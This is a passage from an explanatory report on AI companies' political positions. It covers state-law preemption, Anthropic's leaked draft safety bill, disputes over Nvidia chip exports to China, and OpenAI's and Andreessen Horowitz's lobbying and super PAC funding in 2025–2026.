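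Statements the companies made under their own names are more reliable. Early in 2025 the White House asked for comments on its planned AI strategy. Google requested preemption and "a unified national framework for frontier AI models", meaning the most capable ones. Amazon complained about a growing patchwork of state rules but did not ask Congress to override them. Microsoft and Anthropic did not mention preemption.

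TechNet, a trade association, went further than any of them by suggesting a moratorium on state laws on frontier model development until national standards were in place. Its members included Google and Amazon, but also Anthropic, which opposed the moratorium in June, so the proposal is weak evidence of what Amazon wanted.

Federal lobbying totals show no special effort by Amazon or Google in the second quarter of 2025, when Congress was considering the moratorium, though a company can easily redirect the lobbyists it already employs. Amazon spent $4.5 million that quarter and Google $3.2 million, according to Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending* (2025). Both listed AI as a lobbying subject, but Amazon also listed satellite communications, music licensing and telehealth, among others. In the following quarter, after the moratorium had failed, Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI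 lobbying heats up* (2025) put Amazon at $4.4 million and Google at $3.6 million. Amazon's *2025 Political Engagement Statement* reports no independent campaign spending that year.

Google's own request for preemption and the reported lobbying indicate that Google and Anthropic disagreed on the moratorium. They disagreed less than it appears, because Google had also asked for national rules, which the moratorium did not provide. The evidence that Amazon disagreed with Anthropic comes almost entirely from the Financial Times report.

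### An executive order and a lawsuit

Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) reported that by August 2025 the industry was trying again to block state rules, with Google, OpenAI and Meta pressing both the White House and Congress. In October, after the White House's David Sacks accused Anthropic of scaremongering, Amodei published *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), which stressed how much Anthropic and the administration agreed on. He described the moratorium as a "single proposed amendment" on which they had differed, and repeated that one federal standard would be better than a patchwork of state laws.

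On 20 November, Republicans in Congress tried to add a provision overriding state AI laws to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. Bullock (2025) noted in *AI Federalism* that they had not published the text. The attempt failed, and in December President Trump signed an executive order against such laws instead.

A president cannot repeal a state law. Instead, the order directed federal agencies to challenge state rules and threatened to withhold federal money, as MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) describes. The administration also pressured Republican allies in Florida and Utah.

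The Justice Department's new AI Litigation Task Force won its first case within days of joining it. On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's xAI sued to block a Colorado law aimed at discrimination by AI systems in areas such as hiring. The department joined the suit two weeks later. Jung (2026) reports in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and that a court blocked enforcement completely three days later. State legislators then advanced a narrower replacement. Musk had supported SB 1047, but that bill dealt with catastrophes, so his company's lawsuit does not necessarily mean he had changed his mind. The lawsuit put xAI on the same side as its investor Andreessen Horowitz, which had long argued that many state AI laws are unconstitutional.

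Anthropic took the opposite position from the White House. When it gave money to Public First Action in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed "opposing preemption of state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards" among the group's aims. Google's and Amazon's views of the White House order are less clear. Google had asked Congress for one national rulebook, but suing states one at a time does not produce one, so we can't tell from that request what Google thought of the order. Amazon's complaint about a patchwork is even weaker evidence of its view.

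### The preemption proposals of 2026

In a framework published on 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress to replace state AI laws with a national policy. The framework had no legal force, as Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) explains, but the administration wanted a law by the end of the year. Technology companies and venture capitalists praised it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026). Leading the Future was also advertising in favour of preemption. Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium, released her own 291-page draft of a national law.

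The most important proposal came on 4 June from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Obernolte had said in early 2025 that "We can't preempt something with nothing", but he then promoted the moratorium, which overrode state laws without putting federal rules in their place. The new draft combined federal safety rules with a three-year override of state laws on AI development, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it the best federal framework so far for frontier AI safety, but judged that its sweeping preemption would do more harm than the rest did good. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the draft as the FRONTIER Act in July.

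Anthropic published its own terms six days after the draft appeared. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that transparency was no longer enough and compared frontier models to airliners, which a regulator must test and can ground. The company's *Advanced AI Framework*, released with the essay, set two conditions for preemption. Anthropic (2026) wrote that Congress should override state law only with a federal regime that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework". Even then, Congress should override state law only for the specific functions it was taking over, such as testing for catastrophic risks, and should preserve people's right to sue under state law.

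In 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei was willing to let a federal transparency standard override state disclosure rules. A year later, his conditions for overriding state laws also included mandatory third-party testing and a government power to stop dangerous models.

Google had already asked for the other half of this bargain, national rules in place of state ones. But any such law would also bind Google and Amazon, because they develop Gemini and Nova. Their 2025 statements do not make clear whether they would have accepted outside testing and a power to block models in exchange for uniform rules.

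### The bill Anthropic circulated

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Anthropic confirmed that the draft was genuine. A spokesperson told Politico that it represented the proposals in the June framework, which the spokesperson called "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026).

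The framework and the bill propose the same basic system. Labs would hire independent evaluators to examine their models, and the government could have a dangerous model blocked. But the bill took the weaker option on nearly every choice the framework had left open.

| | Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | The draft bill, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Official standards, possibly licences, and measures to stop labs from picking lenient ones | Register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
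| Who can block a model | An agency directly, or a court at the agency's request | A federal court only |
| When | The model poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite its safeguards | The risk is imminent, and exceeds $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured |
| State laws on frontier AI | Override only in exchange for a federal regime at least as strong as the framework | Override, and bar states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |
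| Later changes to the rules | An agency reviews who is covered every year and may issue rules | The Commerce Department cannot set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe |

The draft would have overridden California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois, SB 315, all of which Anthropic had supported. It would still have let states pass laws on child safety and whistleblowers. It also preserved state common law on liability, the rules that judges have built up through past cases, so people harmed by a model could still have sued for damages.

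The FRONTIER Act would have overridden much the same state laws as Anthropic's draft bill, but Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found Anthropic's version much weaker. The FRONTIER Act would have required standards and licences for evaluators. Bullock predicted that under Anthropic's draft, auditors would compete to sell "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Anthropic had warned about this in June, calling it "evaluator shopping".

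The court procedure drew the angriest response. The Commerce Department would have had to make its own detailed case that a model was dangerous, and the judge would have decided every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have had to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the bill made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that it did not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use.

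Calvin also argued that the bill would probably make it harder for a court to restrict a frontier model. Whether he is right depends on how much state courts would do. No state law lets officials block a model in the way the bill proposed, and SB 53 lets a lab release any model once it has published a report. A state court might still order a lab to stop something dangerous under ordinary law, and a future legislature could create a stronger power. The bill would have prevented both, while creating a federal power that the government could seldom have used.

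The draft did improve on the FRONTIER Act in some ways. Hashim praised its provisions on security inside AI companies, models that escape their developer's control, and AI that automates AI research.

### Why the draft was so weak

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied for the company within days, in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino called the preemption wording "not precise enough" and promised to revise it to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. He also said that it was probably time to reconsider the risk thresholds and that he was open to discussing the court procedure.

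Cimino explained the draft's preemption clause mainly as a compromise. Congressional offices had asked to see the framework as a bill, and some members had deep reservations about passing an AI law that put no limits on state or federal regulation. This is a good explanation of why the clause was there at all. Obernolte had made the same compromise, and Amodei had accepted the principle in 2025.

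But the need to compromise doesn't explain Anthropic's position on evaluators. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act combined preemption with licensing, so Anthropic had no evident need to offer less than a Republican had already sponsored. If it expected to be bargained down, it would have done better to start from the framework's stronger options.

Most of the evidence for a drafting error comes from Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that on 7 December Amodei said he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond what he intended. He also acknowledged mistakes in the process. The ban on states suspending models looks like an error, since the framework had called for narrow preemption and for any ambiguity to favour the states.

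Other parts look deliberate. Leaving the decision to a court was one of the framework's published options, and Cimino defended it by saying the power to halt a model "should be guarded against abuse". He also said the risk thresholds came directly from California law. The $1 billion and 50-person figures did, but California uses them to define the risks a lab must plan for and does not require the risk to be imminent. Anthropic's spokesperson had also stood by the whole bill before the criticism began, which makes the later talk of mistakes less convincing.

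The argument that Anthropic was moving towards its investors' position rests on the content of the bill. The bill would have given Google the single national rulebook it requested in 2025, and would have ended at least part of the patchwork of state laws for Amazon. A law under which the government could rarely block a model would also have protected the revenue on which both companies' stakes depend, but it would have protected Anthropic in the same way. There is no public evidence that either investor asked for the bill or saw it before the leak, and neither has voting shares it could use to insist on it.

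The harshest critics blamed Anthropic's own interests. Hashim thought the bill came from a company that wanted protection from the executive branch after being singled out by it. Anthropic was then fighting the Pentagon in court. Mowshowitz, in a passage that Hashim quotes, judged the company "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than worried about whether it could enforce rules on everyone. That fear explains the court procedure better than investor pressure does, and it fits Cimino's remark about abuse. It explains the evaluators less well, because licensing auditors gives an unfriendly official much less power over a lab than ordering it to withdraw a model does.

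Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and buyers would presumably have preferred light regulation. The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026) dates the news of its filing for a stock market listing to 1 June. Anthropic published its registration statement in late October, after the leak. The timing is suggestive but is consistent with more than one explanation. Anthropic issued its demanding framework nine days after the news of the filing, so preparing to go public did not stop it from publicly asking for strict rules. A sceptic could answer that the framework was written for the public, and that the bill, which was written for legislators, is a better guide to what the company would settle for.

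Anthropic has since taken a stronger position than it held before the leak. On 30 November, eleven days after the company's shares began trading, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for a new law. The law would let the government block the training of a model as well as its release, and outside evaluators would work inside the labs, much as bank supervisors work inside banks. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) summarizes the proposal as a federal law that would mainly set minimum standards, leaving states free to go further in most areas. This position is further from Google's 2025 request than anything Anthropic had proposed before. Democrats, who had just won both houses of Congress, were preparing their own legislation, and Congress had still not overridden SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act.

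## Anthropic and Nvidia on selling AI chips to China

Anthropic disagreed openly with Nvidia over exporting AI chips to China, whereas its disagreement with Google and Amazon over state laws has to be inferred from lobbying reports and policy papers. The dispute with Nvidia continued after Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest in Anthropic.

Since October 2022, American companies have needed a licence from the Commerce Department to sell chips above certain performance limits to China. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the aim of the controls as limiting Chinese companies' access to the computing power they need for the most capable AI models. A lab with more chips can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users. Governments can restrict the best chips because very few factories can make them,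 whereas ideas about how to build AI spread through papers and departing employees.

### The arguments for and against selling

Amodei's argument starts with America's lead in chipmaking. "We are many years ahead of China in our ability to make chips," he said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He expects AI to become powerful enough to shift the military balance, and the best chips are the ingredient China cannot yet make itself. He thinks selling them would give away America's main advantage shortly before it mattered most.

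One objection is that Chinese labs do well with fewer chips. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones, apparently at low cost. In an essay that month, Amodei answered that cheaper training does not make chips less important, because labs put the savings into stronger models and the lab with more chips still has an advantage. Others argue that selling chips abroad spreads American technology and, with it, American influence. Amodei questioned that argument at Davos, according to Analytics India Magazine, saying that AI is unlike earlier technologies and that the sales could narrow America's lead.

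Huang's best argument is that the controls can't stop China from building an AI industry and only determine whose chips it uses. In May 2025 he said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years, and that the controls had given local rivals the drive and state support to catch up. He has also argued that developers who build on Nvidia's chips keep the world's AI on American technology. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country" (quoted in Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

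When the US government allowed sales of a better chip to China in 2026, the Chinese government kept most of the chips out. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China's government would rather build demand for its own chip industry. This weakens Huang's case, because selling chips cannot keep China dependent on American technology if its government refuses to rely on it. Huang could reply that the export controls caused that refusal.

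Technopolis News also reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not let China buy. Chinese labs evidently wanted those chips badly enough to get around the ban, as one would expect from Amodei's argument, but this also means the ban did not keep the chips from them.

### What Nvidia and Microsoft agreed to

On 18 November 2025 Anthropic announced that Nvidia would invest up to $10 billion in it and Microsoft up to $5 billion, in a press release quoted in LatestLY's *Microsoft, NVIDIA and Anthropic Announce Strategic Partnerships To Scale Claude on Azure*. Anthropic in turn committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, which is twice the most the two companies would invest together, and to contract for up to a gigawatt more.

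It is less clear how much of the money they had paid, and when. Anthropic said its February 2026 funding round included part of both investments. Siegler's estimates of the two stakes almost exactly match what the full $10 billion and $5 billion would buy at that round's $380 billion valuation, so he may have used the announced maximums rather than actual payments. A year after its first commitment, Nvidia committed another $10 billion at the IPO.

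The announcement mentioned no board seat for either investor, and nobody has reported that Nvidia has one or can veto Anthropic's decisions. Even with the shares it agreed to buy at the IPO, Nvidia would own about 3% of the company, too little to decide a shareholder vote.

### The GAIN AI Act

Four days before the deal, news reports had named Anthropic and Microsoft as supporters of the GAIN AI Act, a bill that Nvidia was trying to defeat. The bill would have made chip companies fill American orders before selling advanced chips to China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

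Supporters argued that chips were scarce. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and now also heads Public First Action, said in a statement quoted by Gizmodo that every advanced chip sold abroad "is a chip the U.S. cannot use". Nvidia replied that there was no evidence that American buyers were failing to get chips on time, according to the hardware site 3DTested.

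If Nvidia was right about that, the bill would rarely have blocked a sale. It could still have delayed sales, since one supporter quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia Gain Support Before Senate Vote* (2025) wanted sellers to "verify no domestic backlog" first. Some of the bill's opponents did not sell chips. A commentary from the think tank Brookings argued that Congress would do more for America's lead by expanding clean energy for AI and attracting engineers.

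Microsoft and Amazon disagreed with Nvidia, though the evidence is stronger for Microsoft. The Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft publicly supported the bill and that officials at Amazon's cloud business privately told Senate staff they supported it too. Reuters repeated the report but could not immediately verify it. Google and Meta took no position.

Both companies had commercial reasons to want the bill. They buy Nvidia's chips in very large numbers, and the bill would have put them ahead of Chinese customers. investingLive (2025) adds that one clause would have let "trusted entities" export chips without a licence, making it easier for cloud companies to equip data centres abroad. Amazon also designs chips that compete with Nvidia's. Anthropic stood to gain as well, because it rents computing power from these companies and competes with Chinese labs.

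Nvidia spent roughly $3.5 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2025, far more than a year earlier, according to GMT8 Press' *AI War Escalates*. In October, the Senate included the GAIN AI Act in its version of the annual defence bill, but the final bill left it out. Huang met Trump and members of Congress in Washington in early December, as the negotiations were ending. 3DTested called the omission a big win for Nvidia's lobbying. That is plausible, but The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions* notes that some officials had also doubted the law was necessary, since the Commerce Department could already restrict exports.

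### The H200 decision and the rules in late 2026

Until then, the best Nvidia chip that China could legally buy was the H20, which the company had weakened to meet American limits. The Trump administration stopped even H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

In December 2025 Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a much stronger chip one generation behind Blackwell. The Commerce Department began considering applications case by case in January 2026. Nvidia had to route the chips, which a Taiwanese company makes, through the United States, where the government collected a 25% tariff before they went on to China. Trump's decision followed a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, and months of lobbying by Huang, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*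 (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

Approval in Washington did not lead to many deliveries at first. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export licences, had pressed his staff to approve sales faster. But AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported that Kessler told Congress in July that exports so far had been "minimal". Beijing was limiting imports, though it let in a small number of chips in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the US allowed Chinese buyers up to 100,000 chips each, but that they had to keep most of that allowance outside the mainland.

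Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of these chips in the quarter to 25 October. Reuters reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. If Nvidia had sold all 600,000 in that quarter, each would have cost $4,000, a small fraction of the usual price, so either the count is too high or Nvidia recorded most of the sales in other quarters.

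On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping the chips to China. She did not say why or for how long. Huang had resigned five days earlier, and Nvidia gave no reason in its announcement. Technopolis News attributes his departure partly to an affair with the head of a firm under investigation over the smuggling of Nvidia chips into China. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes the new chairman, Harvey Jones, as saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace". The board set up a committee to oversee export controls.

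A new American rule took effect two days after Kress spoke. Chinese companies had been able to avoid the controls by renting chips in other countries. Under the rule, anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know it will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. About 760 H200s would reach it. The rule also requires licences for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because chips sent there might end up in China. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion of data-centre revenue in the following year, although Kress expected demand from other customers to make up for it.

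Congress went further in July, when lawmakers put three export-control measures into the next defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Nvidia and its rival AMD lobbied the White House to remove or weaken the measures, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). On 19 November Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his legal powers to publish information about both companies' licence applications for China (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*).

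*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the last senator who needed to approve the measures did so on 3 December. The measures were not yet law, and Washington still allowed H200 sales case by case, so in early December 2026 Nvidia's own decision and Beijing's restrictions were keeping most H200s out of China.

### What Anthropic said after the deal

Four weeks before the investment, Amodei wrote that the real risk to America's lead was "filling the PRC's data centers with US chips they can't make themselves". He added that Anthropic had given up significant revenue by refusing to serve companies under Chinese control. This suggests commercial advantage was not his only motive.

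Two months after the deal, Amodei was blunter at Davos, calling the H200 decision "crazy" and comparing it to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). TechCrunch's *Anthropic’s CEO stuns Davos with Nvidia criticism* has a fuller version, in which he joked about bragging that Boeing had made the casings, almost certainly a dig at Nvidia. Later that month, in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that blocking chip sales might be the most important step to take. When Anthropic gave money to Public First Action in February, it listed support for chip export controls among the group's aims.

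Nvidia's money therefore did not soften Anthropic's public position in the first three months. The timing makes this stronger evidence, because Nvidia had still not paid at least part of its investment when Amodei spoke at Davos and could have delayed or renegotiated. It went ahead, and later agreed to invest more. But all of these statements came before that second commitment, and they don't show what the companies said to each other in private.

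### Why supply may matter more than shares

In December 2025, Congress dropped a bill that Anthropic supported, and Trump allowed chip sales to China that the company opposed. Nvidia achieved both outcomes through the White House and Congress, and could have done so without owning any Anthropic shares. It did not silence Anthropic, as Amodei neither dropped nor softened his argument. The rules moved towards Anthropic's position in late 2026, but there is no evidence that Anthropic caused the change, and Congress had its own concerns about China and smuggling.

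Nvidia has more power over Anthropic as a supplier than as a shareholder. If Nvidia sold its stake, other investors could buy the shares and Claude would run as before. But if Nvidia delivered chips to Anthropic's cloud providers six months late, Anthropic might have to postpone a model or turn customers away. Outsiders would find it hard to tell a deliberate delay from an ordinary shortage.

GMT8 Press notes that Anthropic uses chips from Amazon and Google as well as Nvidia, so it could move at least part of its work to them if Nvidia punished it for its views. Nvidia would then lose sales to two competitors. TechCrunch wrote that Nvidia alone supplies the chips that power Anthropic's models. That is wrong, but if it were true, the threat would be severe and Anthropic would have more reason to keep quiet. Amazon, which buys Nvidia's chips in bulk, reportedly told Senate staff only in private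 that it supports the GAIN AI Act. It may have been avoiding a quarrel with Nvidia or the White House, or it may simply have preferred to lobby quietly, as companies often do.

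## OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and the super PAC Leading the Future

Until 2026, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz, one of its smaller shareholders, mostly wanted the same things from lawmakers. Both opposed SB 1047 and supported the ten-year ban on state AI laws. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture firm then helped found Leading the Future. By May 2026, OpenAI was endorsing a state safety bill that a lobbying group backed by Andreessen Horowitz opposed. OpenAI employees were also complaining about the Leading the Future network, which Brockman had helped fund.

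### What the network wanted

Leading the Future launched on 25 August 2025 with more than $100 million in backing. Its press release, published in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), described it as the future "political and policy center of gravity for the AI industry". Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz Backs $100 Million Pro-AI Political Push* (2025) reported that the network planned to target "unnecessary regulation", but did not specify which regulation. The network's two organisers, Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, denied that they wanted deregulation and said they wanted "sensible guardrails", according to The Decoder's *Tech investors and AI firms are launching a US political network*.

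Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported in October 2025 that Leading the Future had set up Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) that would advertise on policy while the super PAC worked on elections. On 24 November, four days after Republicans in Congress had tried to put preemption into the defence bill, the network launched its first policy campaign, a $10 million push for a federal law that would override state AI laws. In Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025), Build American AI's executive director, Nathan Leamer, claimed "broad public demand" for a uniform national approach. At that point OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and the network all wanted Congress to preempt state regulation of AI.

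### Where the money came from

Four people supplied nearly all of the super PAC's early money. Election filings show that Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each in 2025, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting*. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz also gave $12.5 million each, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). These gifts make up $50 million of the $50.8 million the super PAC reported in January 2026. The often-cited 2025 total of $125 million is much higher, so it probably includes pledges, or undisclosed gifts to Build American AI.

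Andreessen and Horowitz then gave another $25 million, according to the April filing described in Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026). Leading the Future had said that the Brockmans would give $50 million in all, and it told the New York Times in February that the second half would arrive by the end of March. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that it never arrived. The two investors therefore gave twice as much as the Brockmans.

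OpenAI says that Brockman gave the money in a personal capacity. The filings list Andreessen and Horowitz as individuals too, so the filings alone don't link their firm to the network any more closely than they link OpenAI. But reports of the launch named Andreessen Horowitz itself as a backer, and the firm describes on its website the "policy and political program" it built to defend start-ups. OpenAI has no comparable programme of donations. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, made no political gift larger than $7,000 in 2025, according to Gizmodo.

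Besides donating to Leading the Future, Brockman and his wife gave another $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump.

### Whether OpenAI was a funder

OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, was one of several people who advised on creating the super PACs and Build American AI, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. People in AI policy believe that he picked Vlasto, a longtime Democratic operative, as one of the network's two leaders. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when Transformer asked. The Washington Times, repeating a Wikipedia entry, adds that Lehane held talks before the launch with Collin McCune, Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs.

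Lehane told Wired that he had advised Brockman on political spending only "in a very general way" and that he was no longer involved with the network.

Leamer, however, told Transformer in a text message on 3 May 2026 that four entities were funding his work and that "OpenAI is just one of them". Asked later how the network divided its work, he replied that "the corporate funders all have a say" but that they dealt directly with Moffatt and Vlasto. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, responded that no part of the network had ever received money from OpenAI and that Moffatt and Vlasto alone made its decisions. OpenAI added that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI.

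Most of this can be reconciled. Leamer also wrote that Leading the Future funds Build American AI, so Brockman's money could have reached Leamer's group without a direct gift from Brockman. Leamer may have thought of that money as OpenAI's. The filings fit this explanation, since the four known donors leave less than $1 million of the super PAC's 2025 money unaccounted for. The filings can't rule out a gift from OpenAI to Build American AI, so outsiders have to weigh Leamer's messages against the denials on that question.

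OpenAI probably did not fund the network, but a senior OpenAI executive helped set it up. Leamer, who ran one arm of the network, believed that OpenAI had a say in it, and that belief is hard to dismiss as a bookkeeping error.

### The bill that would have limited lawsuits

OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz took different positions on two Illinois bills. OpenAI first backed SB 3444, which Democratic state senator Bill Cunningham filed in February 2026. The bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, covers disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion of damage. An AI model must have helped cause the disaster, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human involvement in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

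A developer would have been liable for such a disaster only if it caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. To get this protection, it would have had to publish a safety protocol, follow it, and publish a report on each new model.

This would have made some lawsuits harder to win. Suppose a lab tests a model carelessly, and a terrorist then uses the model to make a pathogen that kills 200 people. Under ordinary negligence law, the families could argue that the lab had failed to take reasonable care. Under SB 3444, they would have had to prove recklessness, which roughly means that the lab knew about a serious risk and ignored it. The bill would have protected developers only in the largest disasters, so if the same attack had harmed 50 people and done little damage to property, the families could still have sued for negligence.

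The conditions were easy to meet. The developer would have written its own summary protocol and could have redacted parts of it. It could have skipped the paperwork for a model it did not expect to be materially riskier than an earlier one. A developer could also have qualified by accepting the European Union's safety rules or by letting a federal agency test its models. Lehane had urged a similar idea on Governor Newsom in 2025.

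California's SB 53 already made the largest labs publish their safety plans. This weakens one possible defense of the Illinois bill, that immunity gives labs a reason to publish such plans and keep to them. Illinois would have given up its residents' negligence claims largely in exchange for plans that were already online.

Anthropic opposed SB 3444, as Fortune (2026) reported in April. It backed another bill, SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish safety and child protection plans and made them liable when a model seriously harmed a child. Experts told Fortune that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. The bill stalled in a Senate committee while the deadline moved from March to April and then to May, and on 22 May the Senate sent it back to the committee that assigns bills, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

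### The bill that became law

By then OpenAI was backing SB 315. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes it as close to the California and New York laws, with one large addition, an annual independent audit of whether the developer has met the law's requirements. The developer must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

| | SB 3444 | SB 315 |
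|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those with a model that used over 10²⁶ operations or cost over $100 million in computing | Mainly those with a model that used over 10²⁶ operations and yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Optional, in return for protection from lawsuits | Compulsory from 2028 |
| Outside audit | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Incident reports | None | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
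| Lawsuits over disasters | Only for intentional or reckless conduct | No special protection for developers |
| Fines | None for failing to publish a plan | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| OpenAI | Supported it, then withdrew support | Endorsed it in May 2026 |
| Result | Stalled in committee | Governor signed it on 6 July 2026 |

The audit checks whether a lab has followed its own safety plan. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, pointed out that a lab could do this and still release a dangerous model. The audit makes it harder for a lab to ignore its plan, but does little to strengthen a weak one.

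### Why OpenAI switched

Lehane explained the new approach in Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*. Congress was deadlocked, he said, so OpenAI would persuade large states to pass matching laws and "de facto create a national standard". He called this "reverse federalism" and compared it to the technology industry's campaign on data privacy, in which lobbyists got nearly identical laws passed in one state after another. Illinois legislators estimate that their state, California and New York make up about 40% of the American AI market.

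A company can want this for purely commercial reasons, because a lab that serves the whole country can build one compliance system if the big states' rules agree. Politico also noted that the state laws OpenAI favoured created little new liability for catastrophes.

But that does not explain why OpenAI accepted the audits. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who has often fought OpenAI over state bills, told Politico he would have expected the company to ask Illinois to copy California and New York and leave the audits out. He was "pleasantly surprised" that it had not, and thought the endorsement looked like "a deliberate reset".

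OpenAI's employees may have contributed to the change. Transformer reports that they had expressed disappointment about the company's support for SB 3444 in the weeks before OpenAI dropped it. But SB 3444 also had little chance of passing, so OpenAI gave up very little by abandoning it. Staff objections, the state-by-state strategy and the bill's poor prospects were all reasons to support SB 315 instead, and no public evidence shows which mattered most.

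### Who opposed SB 315

Andreessen Horowitz published a letter against SB 1047 but not against SB 315. The opposition to SB 315 came from the American Innovators Network, which the firm helped launch in April 2025 to represent small technology companies. The incubator Y Combinator was also a partner at the launch, and the network still listed Andreessen Horowitz as a partner a year later. The network had already sent New York's legislators a memo against the RAISE Act in 2025, according to Route Fifty's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025).

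Its director, Jeremy Kudon, criticized the bill's audits in The Center Square's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026). He said no American company was accredited to audit frontier models and the bill did not make clear what an auditor would measure. He also feared that start-ups would lose the chance to build on open models.

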